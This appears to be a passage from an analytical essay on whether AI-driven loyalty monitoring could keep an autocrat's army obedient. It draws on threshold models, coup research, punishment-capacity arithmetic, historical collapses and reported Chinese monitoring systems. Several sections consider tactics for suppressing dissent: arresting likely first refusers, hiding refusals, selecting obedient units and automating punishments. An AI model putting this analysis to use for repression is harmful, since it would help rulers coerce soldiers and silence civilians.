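Officers can also use a purge against their rivals. Some of the men Yaycı chose for the FETÖ-Meter unit had been defendants in earlier trials over alleged coup plots, and blamed Gülen's followers for prosecuting them. A former member of the unit told Turkut and Yıldız that the system drew on lists these men had already made, and that some of the people listed were dead. If this is true, the spreadsheet presented private grudges as objective scores. Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe officials exaggerating threats because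 finding enemies makes them look loyal. A ruler who rewards accusations will receive more of them, regardless of how many plotters there are.

### Do purges reduce the risk of a coup?

The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth found that dictators tend to purge their military rivals when those rivals are temporarily weak, rather than when a coup is most likely. One such time is soon after the dictator has himself taken power in a coup. She argues that a purge is most likely to provoke a coup when the rivals are strong enough to carry one out.

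Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson found that leaders who purged their opponents after surviving a failed coup stayed in power longer than those who did not. This is some evidence that purges help rulers. But if Sudduth is right, rulers purge when they are already fairly safe, and would often have survived longer anyway. A failed coup also exposes some of the plotters, which gives the ruler much better information than software would before anyone had acted.

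Rulers usually purge selectively. Edward Goldring and Austin Matthews collected data on elites in 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020. They found that dictators were more likely to purge members of the group that had come to power with them, whose own connections made them more dangerous. Dictators also tended to imprison these people instead of killing or dismissing them, which Goldring and Matthews attribute partly to fear of retaliation by other elites.

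None of these studies tests purges based on AI, but they suggest that rulers often hold back because they fear the reaction, and not only because they don't know whom to remove. A more accurate list would help a ruler decide whom to remove, but it would reduce the risk of a reaction only if the ruler could remove the people on it before they, or officers who feared being next, could respond.

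## How monitoring could stop refusal from spreading

An officer who refuses an order alone will probably go to prison, but one who refuses along with the rest of his regiment may be safe. Monitoring could therefore keep an army obedient by making each officer expect that the others won't join him, even if it can't identify the disloyal ones.

### Private and public opinions

*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including many of the revolutionaries. It attributes the surprise to preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views in public. A CIA study concluded in September 1977 that Iran was an island of stability, 16 months before the shah fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the shah would survive.

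In Kuran's model, people choose whether to publicly support the government or the opposition. They consider the rewards and punishments for supporting each side, which depend on how many others support it, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. They ignore the effect on who governs, because one person's support hardly changes that. Someone who hates the government will therefore keep praising it while the opposition looks weak. If the opposition starts to look stronger, the people who hate the government most switch first, which makes switching safer for everyone else.

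Kuran was explaining popular revolutions, not coups, but his model gives more weight to influential people, and he gives the example of a lieutenant stationed in the capital. The model fits less well for a general who commands the capital's garrison, because he knows that his choice could decide who governs.

### Ten officers and their thresholds

An officer's threshold is the number of others who must refuse an order before he refuses too. The idea comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), where a person's threshold is the point at which he starts to gain more than he loses by joining in. In a refusal cascade, each refusal makes the next person more willing to refuse.

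Suppose ten officers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The officer with threshold 0 refuses on his own. His refusal is enough for the officer with threshold 1 to refuse too, their two refusals are enough for the next, and eventually all ten refuse.

If the secret police arrest the first officer beforehand, none of the other nine refuses, because none of them is willing to go first. Their opinions haven't changed. The result is the same if the police arrest nobody but monitoring frightens the officers enough to raise every threshold by one. But if the ruler then orders them to fire on a crowd, and the order outrages them enough to lower every threshold by one, all ten refuse again.

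Granovetter's own example was a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, all of whom end up rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with a single rioter. He warns that it is hazardous to infer what people want from what the group does. In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are no higher than x, then

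r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the cascade stops when r no longer changes.

The chain of ten officers is unusually fragile because each step depends on one person. The table compares it with a group of 20 officers, two at each threshold from 0 to 9.

| What happens | Ten officers | 20 officers |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | All 10 refuse | All 20 refuse |
| The police arrest one officer with threshold 0 | None of the other 9 refuses | All of the other 19 refuse |
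| Fear raises every threshold by one | None refuses | None refuses |
| An order to fire then lowers every threshold by one | All 10 refuse | All 20 refuse |

A single arrest stops refusal from spreading only in the smaller group. Fear stops it in both groups until the ruler gives an order that outrages everyone.

### Why officers watch each other during a coup

Coups depend on similar expectations, as Singh argues in *Seizing Power*. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes him describing coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". On this view, the side that other officers expect to win wins, even if it is weaker and less popular.

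Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to make victory look inevitable. Plotters often try to do this by seizing the main radio station and announcing that they are in control. In an interview with WNYC Studios, *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he said such announcements are usually premature but can come true if unit commanders believe them. The correlation doesn't prove that the announcement causes the victory, because plotters who already have a lot of support can also capture a radio station more easily.

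*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) presents a formal model in which officers want to join a coup only if others do. When a regime survives a coup attempt, the officers learn that it is relatively strong, and each knows that the others have learned this too. They may then never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects to rebel alone.

A simpler calculation shows why dissatisfaction may not be enough. Suppose that joining a successful coup would be worth G to an officer, joining a failed one would cost him L, and he believes the chance of success is q. Joining pays if qG is larger than (1 − q)L, which rearranges to:

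q > L / (G + L)

If an officer's loss from a failed coup (L) would be four times his gain from a successful one (G), he needs to believe that the chance of success (q) is more than 80 per cent before he joins. If he comes to hate the ruler so much that G doubles, 67 per cent is enough. But if he expects nobody else to join, q is close to zero, and he would take part only if G were enormous. Monitoring could deter him by raising L, or by making him doubt the other officers, which would lower q.

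### Arresting the people who would refuse first

AI could help a ruler find and remove the officers with the lowest thresholds. The evidence that it could identify them is poor, because most armies have few past refusals for software to learn from. But in a fragile group, even a random arrest would help the ruler. If the police happened to arrest the officer with threshold 5 in the group of ten, five officers would refuse and the rest would wait for a sixth. Averaged over all ten possible arrests, 4.5 of the remaining nine officers would refuse. In the group of 20, any single arrest would leave all the others refusing.

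Arrests are also less effective if people sometimes act out of character, as Macy and Evtushenko found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020). They simulated groups of 100 people who needed to see an average of 25 others join in before doing so themselves. When people followed these thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups had a full cascade. With a little randomness, every group did. Randomness made little difference in groups of ten, where fewer people could start a cascade by accident. For example, if each officer has a one in 1,000 chance of refusing on impulse on a given day, the chance that somebody does is about 1 per cent in a group of ten but 63 per cent in a group of 1,000.

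Removing likely leaders may therefore work better in a small palace guard than across a whole army. But in Macy and Evtushenko's model, people can join and drop out again freely, whereas a soldier who refuses on impulse may be jailed before anyone can follow his example.

The best archival evidence on early arrests concerns civilians. Christopher Sullivan used confidential police records from Guatemala's civil war to compare repression of secret organising, such as meetings and training, with repression of open protest. Open opposition tended to fall after repression of secret organising and rise after repression of open protest. This supports acting early, but the police may also have found it easier to break up movements that were already weak. Among soldiers, the closest evidence is Matthews's finding that regimes with political officers faced fewer coup attempts, which could reflect arrests,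 deterrence or both.

### Making it dangerous to talk

Officers who can talk to each other can agree to refuse together, so none of them has to refuse first. For example, five officers who would each refuse only if the other four did can all refuse if they agree on it beforehand, but will all obey if they can't communicate. Monitoring makes it dangerous to propose such an agreement, because the officer who suggests it may be speaking to an informer or near a phone that is recording him.

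A laboratory experiment by Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui provides the most direct evidence. In their game, a leader could take money from one or both of two other players, and failed only if both resisted. Without communication, leaders left both players alone 7 per cent of the time. When the two players could send each other non-binding messages, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 per cent. Players wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used what they read to choose their victims. The experiment is good evidence of cause and effect, but the players risked only small sums of money.

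Surveillance can damage trust for a long time. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared East German counties on either side of district borders where the density of Stasi informers differed. People in counties with more informers trusted others less and took less part in politics years after reunification. The comparison is fairly convincing because neighbouring counties were otherwise similar. However, it doesn't measure whether soldiers became less likely to join others in refusing orders.

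Surveillance can also provoke open resistance. Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski found that Polish communities with more secret police officers under communism had more protests but less sabotage. They argue that surveillance angered people and gave them a reason to show their loyalties openly. If soldiers reacted the same way, monitoring might reduce leaks and deliberately slow work but make open refusal more likely.

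### Keeping early refusals secret

A refusal can encourage other officers only if they hear about it. If the second of the ten officers never learns that the first has refused, the cascade stops at one. AI could help the ruler detect a refusal within minutes, for example from vehicles that haven't moved or a sudden burst of messages, and block the news before it reaches other units.

A ruler might also want to keep news of protests from his officers. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* models a protest as a public signal that helps elites coordinate a coup. They "overreact" to it because they know that everyone else has seen it too. But blocking news completely is hard. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the plotters failed to shut down the news channel CNN Türk in time, and President Erdoğan used it to show that he was still free.

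Governments do try to block communication that could help people act together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together for collective action. This shows that the censors feared collective action, but not whether removing the posts prevented any. Blocking communication can backfire. Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places after Egypt cut off internet and mobile phone service in January 2011, perhaps because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. Cutting off an army's communications may also stop the ruler's orders from reaching it.

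The evidence that fits the threshold model least well comes from a field experiment in Hong Kong. Before a protest march in 2016, Davide Cantoni and three colleagues told some university students how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Students who learned that more people were going than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, apparently because they felt less needed. If officers reacted the same way, hiding refusals would be useless or counterproductive. But the march was legal and fairly safe, so the students needed safety in numbers much less than a soldier who faces a court martial does. No comparable experiment has tested soldiers, and the evidence that hiding refusals would stop them from spreading is weak.

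### Paying or moving discontented soldiers

A ruler who learns that a regiment is angry about late pay can pay the soldiers what they are owed. Removing this grievance would raise their thresholds for refusing, and it requires information about groups, which is easier to get than a reliable judgement of each soldier.

The ruler can also separate friends. Granovetter imagines someone who will join in once half of a crowd of 100 has done so, and who gives each friend's choice twice the weight of a stranger's. With no friends in the crowd, he would stay out if 48 people had joined. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are among the 48, the share he perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and he joins. If the ruler had sent those friends to other garrisons and replaced them with strangers who held the same views, he would have perceived only 48 per cent and stayed out.

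Gabriel Leon found that countries that spent less on their armed forces, relative to the size of their economies, had more coups. This fits the idea that rulers can buy loyalty, but it is weak evidence about payments aimed at particular regiments. Xu Xu found that as digital surveillance expanded in China, local governments arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who could tell which regiments were harmless might likewise cut their pay.

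Payments also encourage complaints, because regiments will notice that the angry ones get more money. The ruler needs soldiers to keep voicing grievances where his software can detect them, and they will do this less if monitoring has made conversation dangerous.

### When everyone looks loyal

Fear makes disloyal officers behave like loyal ones, so a ruler who frightens his army may know less about it than before. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* makes this argument about citizens, whose feigned loyalty can mislead a ruler about their discontent. It adds that fear can quickly turn to anger once people see that the surveillance works less well than they thought. Kuran's article on 1989, *Now out of Never*, argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of communism so well that they misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising. Opposition was "poised to grow explosively" if enough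 people lost their fear.

Kuran measures this hidden danger with what he calls revolutionary potential, the share of people who would join the opposition in a revolution minus the share who must appear to support it before the revolution can start. In a country where half the people must appear to support the opposition and 80 per cent would then join, the potential is 0.3. In another where 20 per cent is enough and everyone would then join, it is 0.8. Nobody openly supports the opposition in either country beforehand, so a ruler can't tell them apart by watching what people do in public.

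Even accurate information about average discontent might not warn a ruler. In another of Granovetter's examples, the average threshold in a crowd of 100 stays at 25 while the spread changes. About six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above.

Suppose three of ten officers would refuse even routine orders on their own, while the other seven would wait until four people had refused. Monitoring again raises the number of earlier refusals each officer waits for by one.

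| Order | Refusals without monitoring | Refusals with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 3 | 0 |
| Unpopular, lowering every threshold by one | 10 | 3 |
| Outrageous, lowering every threshold by two | 10 | 10 |

Monitoring protects the ruler against refusal when an order is unpopular, but not when it is outrageous. He also loses the warning he would have had from seeing three officers refuse routine orders. Without it, he may be more willing to give an outrageous order, and his first sign of trouble would be all ten officers refusing at once.

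Monitoring is likely to prevent mass refusal if it raises people's thresholds for refusing by more than any order or crisis lowers them, and if early refusals stay isolated. A cautious ruler can reduce the risk by never giving an order that tests his army too severely. Fear is more likely to give way suddenly to mass refusal when one event angers many officers, or when they all discover at once that the system is unreliable.

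AI would largely solve the ruler's information problem if it could identify the three bold officers while they were still obeying. But the methods for inferring attitudes are least accurate for people who hide them, so for now monitoring is probably better at frightening officers than at revealing what they think. Secret monitoring would distort their behaviour less, but it wouldn't deter anyone, and the officers would start to suspect it once the ruler acted on what he had learned.

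Threshold models explain sudden collapses well in hindsight but are hard to use for prediction, because nobody can observe the thresholds. In 1989 Kuran cited the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that even extremely badly run regimes tend to last if their ruling elites stay united, with Albania and North Korea as examples. Albania's communists lost power in 1992, while North Korea's ruling family still governs.

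## Why mass refusal can still defeat monitoring

Software can identify an officer who refuses an order, but other people have to arrest, try and guard him. A regime can therefore investigate and punish only a limited number of people in a given time. If more officers refuse than that, some will escape punishment even when the software has identified them all.

### How safe each refuser is

Let n be the number of officers who refuse and K the regime's punishment capacity. When n is no larger than K, the regime can punish everyone. Once n is larger than K, and if the regime picks its victims at random, each refuser's risk is

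risk = K/n

| Officers who refuse | Risk to each if K = 50 | Risk to each if K = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

AI could raise K by preparing case files or tracking down people in hiding, but the regime would still need cells and guards. Even if AI raised K tenfold, a tenfold increase in refusers would return each one's risk of punishment to its previous level.

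A ruler can also make up for a low risk of punishment with a harsh penalty. Roman commanders sometimes punished a mutinous unit by decimation, in which the men drew lots and one in ten was killed by his comrades. This worked only if the other nine were willing to kill him. If only a share s of the people who carry out punishments still do their jobs, each refuser's risk falls to sK/n. If 1,000 officers refuse, K is 50, and four in five of the military police stay at home, each officer's risk falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

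This model probably understates what monitoring can do, because a ruler doesn't have to punish people at random. He could announce that he will punish the first 50 to refuse. If his software can establish who refused first, nobody will want to be among those 50, so the other 950 may never refuse. Officers can get around this by all refusing at once, but they would have to agree on it beforehand, and monitoring makes such conversations dangerous.

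A regime can also spread its punishments over time. If it can punish 50 people a month, it could punish all 1,000 refusers in 20 months, provided it survived that long and kept good records. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts a similar case on a small scale in China, where the government relaxed its covid rules after the protests of November 2022 while detaining or pressuring some of the protesters. An officer should therefore expect a much higher risk than K/n if he thinks the regime will last, but he has little to fear from its records if he thinks it will fall next week.

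### The last-mile problem

Lian calls the gap between detecting disloyalty and acting on it AI's "last-mile problem". Delivery firms use the term for the final stretch to the customer's door, which is often the most expensive part. Lian expects the costs for autocrats to rise.

Checking the software's reports adds to the burden of monitoring. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, if people have to confirm each alert, alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

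Some punishments need very few people, however. A payroll system can stop a salary without sending anyone to the officer's door.

| Punishment | What software can do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of pay | Stop the salary or freeze a bank account | Controlling armed soldiers who have no money |
| No promotion | Take the officer off the list | Finding someone else for the post |
| Loss of access | Cancel his passes and passwords | Keeping him out if he forces his way in |
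| Loss of communications | Disable his phone or radio | Taking orders to his unit some other way |
| Prison | Issue a warrant and locate him | Arresting, trying and guarding him |

For the first four punishments, K is almost unlimited. A ruler could stop the pay of 1,000 officers in an afternoon, even if he could jail only 50 of them. These punishments could strongly deter shirking or leaking, where each person acts alone and has a career to lose, but they are a much riskier response to a mass refusal. A regiment that has lost its pay still has its weapons and now has a shared grievance, and a regiment without radios can't receive the ruler's orders.

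The reported use of China's Health Code against bank depositors in Henan is probably the closest real example of automated punishment. An official inquiry found that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red, and the authorities punished five of those responsible. Enforcing the red codes still depended on people such as station staff, who turned travellers away. But refusing someone entry is much easier on the conscience than shooting him. Automation could therefore make refusal a weaker check on those in power, by dividing a punishment into steps so small that few people would refuse to carry out any one of them.

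Machines that could arrest an armed officer would largely solve Lian's problem, but they would do so by replacing the ruler's police rather than monitoring them.

### How often armies refuse

The best comparative evidence on refusal comes from uprisings. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers 40 "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014. In each, a mostly peaceful mass movement demanded that the ruler or regime go, the police failed to contain it, and the ruler needed the army. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, shifted its loyalty in 15 by staying in barracks or openly siding with the opposition, and staged a coup in six.

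So armies failed to defend the ruler in slightly more than half of these crises. Croissant and colleagues excluded protests that ended before the ruler needed troops, so this isn't the rate at which armies refuse orders in general. If monitoring helped a regime prevent large protests, that success wouldn't appear in their data.

They also looked at what distinguished the armies that repressed protests. The last column of this table is calculated from their totals.

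| Feature of the regime or army | Army repressed, feature present | Army repressed, feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| The military ran the government | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| The ruler filled key posts from his own ethnic group, region or similar circle | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| The army had a troubling human-rights record | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| At least one agency controlled, spied on or balanced the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

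The last row, which is the closest to loyalty monitoring, shows that armies that another agency watched or balanced were, if anything, less likely to defend the ruler. In *Military Defection*, Dahl (2016) likewise found that security forces were more likely to defect where rulers had used a wide range of coup-proofing measures. She suggests that this helps explain why regimes that look extremely stable can collapse quickly.

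The two results suggest that a ruler can't count on surveillance to make his army fire on a crowd, but neither shows that watching an army makes it disloyal. Rulers who already distrust their armies have more reason to watch them, and Croissant and colleagues' category includes rival forces such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards as well as agencies that mainly spy. With only 40 cases, a few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably.

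The third row probably reflects what officers expect to happen to them if the ruler falls. Those who have tortured or killed for him may face trial under a new government, so they have a reason to keep defending him. One article in the Journal of Democracy (2026) argues that opponents can encourage an autocrat's allies to defect by making it easier to leave, as well as harder to stay. An amnesty might therefore undermine a regime more than any attempt to evade its monitoring.

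In 12 of the 19 cases where the army obeyed and used violence, the ruler still lost power within a year, most often because of pressure from inside his own coalition. After Polish troops shot striking shipyard workers in 1970, for example, Władysław Gomułka's colleagues in the Politburo forced him out.

Croissant and colleagues treat the army's decision as one made by its top generals for the whole institution. The K/n model fits this case badly, because any regime can punish as few as five generals. Generals who refuse together can still be safe, because they command many of the people who would have to arrest them. Xu Qinxian did not have this protection when he refused in 1989, because other commanders obeyed.

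### Five regimes whose forces gave way

East Germany's leaders knew a lot about the protest in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, because people had been demonstrating there every Monday and the Stasi had informers in the groups involved. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, wanted the protests stopped. The authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and members of the ruling party's workers' militia, though some militiamen stayed away. Around 70,000 people marched, more than the authorities had prepared for. Local officials could not get a clear decision from Berlin, so they told their forces to hold back unless the crowd attacked. Nobody gave an order to fire, so most of the men never had to decide whether to refuse one. Knowing who the organisers were didn't help officials who were unsure what their own forces would do against a crowd that size.

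In Romania, the army at first obeyed Nicolae Ceaușescu's order to fire. Soldiers killed dozens of people in the city of Timișoara from 17 December 1989, but by 20 December the troops there were returning to barracks. On 22 December the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. The official finding was suicide, but many officers suspected that Ceaușescu had ordered his death. General Victor Stănculescu, who had put a healthy leg in plaster to avoid further orders, replaced him. Stănculescu sent the troops in Bucharest back to barracks, Ceaușescu fled, and soldiers shot him on 25 December. Ceaușescu's secret police, the Securitate, had watched the army for decades, but even a complete file on each soldier in Timișoara would not have shown that he would fire at first and stop within three days.

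Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, was one of the leaders of the Soviet coup of August 1991. His agency had been tapping the phones of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. The plotters prepared to storm the building with forces that included Alpha, the KGB's commando unit. Alpha's officers refused to take part, several army generals stalled, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The plotters had misjudged Alpha even though they controlled the KGB, the country's main surveillance agency.

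The evidence of refusal in Tunisia is weaker than it first seemed. According to a story that spread widely in January 2011, the army's commander, General Rachid Ammar, refused President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali's order to fire on protesters. Later accounts dispute that Ben Ali gave this order. Croissant and colleagues do describe soldiers climbing out of armoured vehicles to take pictures with demonstrators. A clearer act of defiance came from the police, who did much of the regime's surveillance and most of the shooting. On 14 January Samir Tarhouni, the commander of a police anti-terrorism unit, detained relatives of the president's wife at Tunis airport. Ben Ali left for Saudi Arabia that day.

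The Syrian army's collapse in 2024 best shows how mass desertion can exceed a state's capacity to punish it. Rebels began an offensive on 27 November, took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Many soldiers took off their uniforms and went home, and about 2,000 crossed into Iraq. Bashar al-Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise for career soldiers on 4 December, too late to help. His intelligence agencies were large and brutal, but they could not catch and punish thousands of deserters in 11 days, and soon their own staff were fleeing. The army also collapsed because it was badly paid and because Assad's allies, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, were weaker or busy with other wars.

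Syria's soldiers deserted during an armed offensive, while the troops in the other four cases faced mostly unarmed crowds. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found a similar difference across many campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent ones. A ruler whose software looks for soldiers planning to flee might therefore miss those who would stay at their posts but do nothing during a peaceful uprising.

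### Beijing in 1989 and Iran in 2026

China's leaders also failed at first. In May 1989 crowds in Beijing blocked the troops sent to impose martial law. Most of the soldiers did not use their weapons, and they withdrew. On the night of 3 June the leadership sent in troops with tanks and ordered them to clear Tiananmen Square. Soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, and possibly many more. There were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with protesters, but Croissant and colleagues note that no intact unit joined the demonstrators.

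Some soldiers did refuse. That December, the South China Morning Post reported that an internal army review had found serious breaches of discipline by about 110 officers, and that 1,400 soldiers had dropped their weapons and run away. If the force numbered about 200,000, as some historians estimate, the soldiers who ran were less than 1 per cent of it. The army could do without them, and because they had acted separately, it could punish many of them later.

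In January 2026 Iran's security forces obeyed on a much larger scale. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes protests by millions of people in all 31 provinces, despite AI street cameras. It attributes the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and says more than 30,000 people may have died, but cites no source. The Iranian government acknowledged 3,117 deaths. Iran cut off the internet on 8 January, so outsiders can't easily tell how many members of its forces refused orders.

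The regime clearly had enough people willing to shoot, but this doesn't show that monitoring made them willing. Many members of the Revolutionary Guards have salaries, beliefs and legal risks tied to the regime's survival. Christoph Dworschak's research, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, emphasises another influence, the forces' beliefs about which side will win. If Iranian officers expected the regime to last, they also had to expect that it would eventually punish them for refusing.

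### Why past obedience is a poor guide

Suppose an officer has received 500 orders and obeyed every one. If his chance of refusing were p each time, the chance of no refusals would be (1 − p)^500. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.6 per cent, so a statistician could be fairly confident that his true refusal rate was lower than that.

This calculation assumes that the next order will resemble the previous ones. If those 500 orders concerned training, patrols and paperwork, they are little help in predicting whether he would obey an order to shoot students. Better software would not fix this, because he has never received an order of that kind and the evidence it needs doesn't exist yet.

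Even a unit's record of violence can mislead a model that predicts obedience. Alpha stormed the television tower in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, in January 1991, killing 14 civilians and losing one of its own officers. Soviet leaders then avoided responsibility for the attack. A model relying only on this record would have rated Alpha highly reliable seven months later. But the memory of Vilnius was probably one reason its officers refused in Moscow, since they could expect their superiors to abandon them again. A model could have made the opposite mistake with China's 38th Group Army, whose commander refused to lead it against the protesters in May 1989, but whose troops did much of the killing in June.

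Past violence may still help a little with prediction, on average. In Croissant and colleagues' data, armies with a troubling human-rights record repressed protests in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for other armies. A ruler could also collect better evidence by ordering units to break up small protests first, but he would risk a unit refusing and other units hearing about it.

### Sending only the units that will obey

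Probably the best argument that monitoring could overcome mass refusal is that a ruler doesn't need his whole army to obey if he can work out which units will. He could send those units and leave the rest in barracks, where they would get no orders they might refuse. He would only need to rank regiments by how likely they are to obey, much as Whole Foods ranked its stores by how likely they were to unionize.

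Rulers have chosen which units to send against protesters without AI. In May 1980, Chun Doo-hwan, the general who was taking power in South Korea, sent troops from his home region of Kyongsang to suppress protests in Kwangju, a city in the rival region of Cholla. Hundreds of people died. In 2011, Bahrain's Sunni rulers used a force that included many foreign Sunnis against mainly Shia protesters, and Assad sent crack units against protesters in Syria. These rulers selected units by region or religion, which any personnel file would record. With AI, they might also learn whether a regiment's soldiers had relatives in the protesting city, or whether their messages had become angrier that week.

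How much this would help depends on how many units the ruler needs. Suppose an army has 20 regiments, each deciding independently whether to fire. Ten are reliable, each with a 5 per cent chance of refusing, and ten are doubtful, each with a 40 per cent chance.

| Regiments needed | How the ruler chooses them | Chance that all of them obey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | At random | 46% |
| 3 | Reliable ones only | 86% |
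| 15 | All ten reliable ones and five doubtful ones | 5% |

If the ruler needs three regiments, knowing which ones are reliable nearly doubles the chance that none will refuse. If protests have spread across the country and he needs 15, he will have to use five doubtful ones even if he knows exactly which regiments are reliable. He might manage with a few refusals, but in practice one refusal would make the next more likely.

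South Korea fits this pattern. The 1987 protests took place in every region and included much of the urban middle class. The army did not crush them, although the country's rulers had filled its top posts with officers from their own region. The size of the protests was not the only difference from 1980, when the army did crush protests, because American pressure and the coming Seoul Olympics also discouraged a crackdown. The Philippine army in 1986 is another of the few that abandoned the ruler despite having loyalists at the top.

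Selecting units also causes problems after the crisis. The same few regiments have to do the killing each time, and the others learn that the ruler doesn't trust them. Croissant and colleagues warn that building up rival forces can create resentment in the parts of an army that feel neglected. Assad's crack units helped him survive the uprising of 2011, but they could not hold every city in 2024, and much of the rest of his army went home.

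## Reported systems for monitoring officials and party members in China

To choose reliable units and officials, a ruler needs monitoring that works outside a laboratory. Most public reports of such systems come from China, where more than 50 million people were on the government payroll in 2016. Nearly all are meant to detect corruption. A few are supposed to measure loyalty, but no public evidence shows that they can.

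### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, developed the Zero Trust system with the Communist Party's discipline inspectors. The fullest account is a South China Morning Post article by Chen (2019), *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, which relies mostly on anonymous researchers and officials.

Zero Trust could search more than 150 protected government databases and map each official's family and friends. It looked for events such as a jump in bank savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract, in the official's name or a relative's. It then estimated the chance that the event involved corruption, and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a road that the government had paid for in a village had been built.

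Discipline inspectors trained the system by hand-labelling whatever looked unusual in the data, based on their experience of past cases. If the inspectors had usually left well-connected officials alone, the system may have learned to overlook such officials too.

People made the final decision. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in the city of Ningxiang, told Chen that his office used the results only as a reference and had to verify them. A superior could also contact an official early and warn him against "further, bigger mistakes". One researcher admitted that the system was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions.

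According to Chen, Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 for misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Chen gives no source for the total and doesn't report how many officials the system wrongly flagged, so we can't calculate its precision or recall. The party had disciplined more than 1.4 million people over the same period, so the 8,721 would be about 0.6 per cent of them. The trial covered about 1 per cent of the country, so the system may have found a large share of the local cases, or inspectors may have credited it with cases they would have found anyway.

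The trial took place in 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote. A researcher said these places were chosen to avoid "large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", especially the most powerful ones. The trial still met resistance. In Xiushui county, a discipline official said nobody was willing to hand over the data, though officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Others objected that no law authorised a computer to search sensitive databases. By early 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county had switched the system off.

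The article's headline suggests that Zero Trust was too efficient for the officials it monitored. That may be true, but a system's developers have a reason to prefer that explanation for its failure. The local governments, which didn't respond to Chen, may have had other reasons for dropping it, such as false alarms or the cost of checking alerts. In any case, a monitoring system that needs data from many offices gives the people in those offices a chance to obstruct it.

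### The Hefei device

The best-known claim to measure loyalty itself came from the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a research institute in Anhui province. It posted a video about its "Smart Political Education Bar" for the party's anniversary on 1 July 2022. The video showed a man taking a test at a screen and then receiving a score and an analysis, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party*. The institute wrote in a summary that the equipment combined his facial expressions with his brain waves, recorded by electroencephalogram (EEG), and the electrical conductivity of his skin, which rises when he sweats.

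The post disappeared soon after Chinese internet users attacked it, some comparing it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Part of the text survives in the Internet Archive. Radio Free Asia quotes a passage in which the institute claimed to measure how well people concentrated on, recognised and mastered political education, so that organisers could improve their teaching. *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* (Huang, 2022) quotes a further aim of strengthening members' determination to be grateful to the party and follow it. Radio Free Asia instead describes gratitude and obedience as things the device could measure. Whether the institute claimed to detect loyalty therefore depends partly on which account is right.

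Asia Financial, citing The Times, reports that the institute monitored 43 party members from its own research team. Babel's *China has created an artificial intelligence system that reads the thoughts* says only that the institute invited 43 members to test the technology. None of these reports mentions a measure of accuracy or a comparison with people known to be disloyal. A real test would need both, and a research team promoting its own invention is unlikely to include many disloyal members.

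In any case, 43 people would be too few to establish the device's accuracy. Even if it had judged all of them correctly, its true error rate could still be almost 7 per cent, because a device with that error rate would have a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 43 judgements. If it judged each of the party's roughly 100 million members once, that rate would produce nearly seven million wrong judgements.

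Attention is a poor sign of loyalty, even when measured perfectly. A committed member may be bored by a speech they have heard ten times, while a critic may study it closely for contradictions. The device also relied partly on inferring feelings from faces, a method with weak scientific support.

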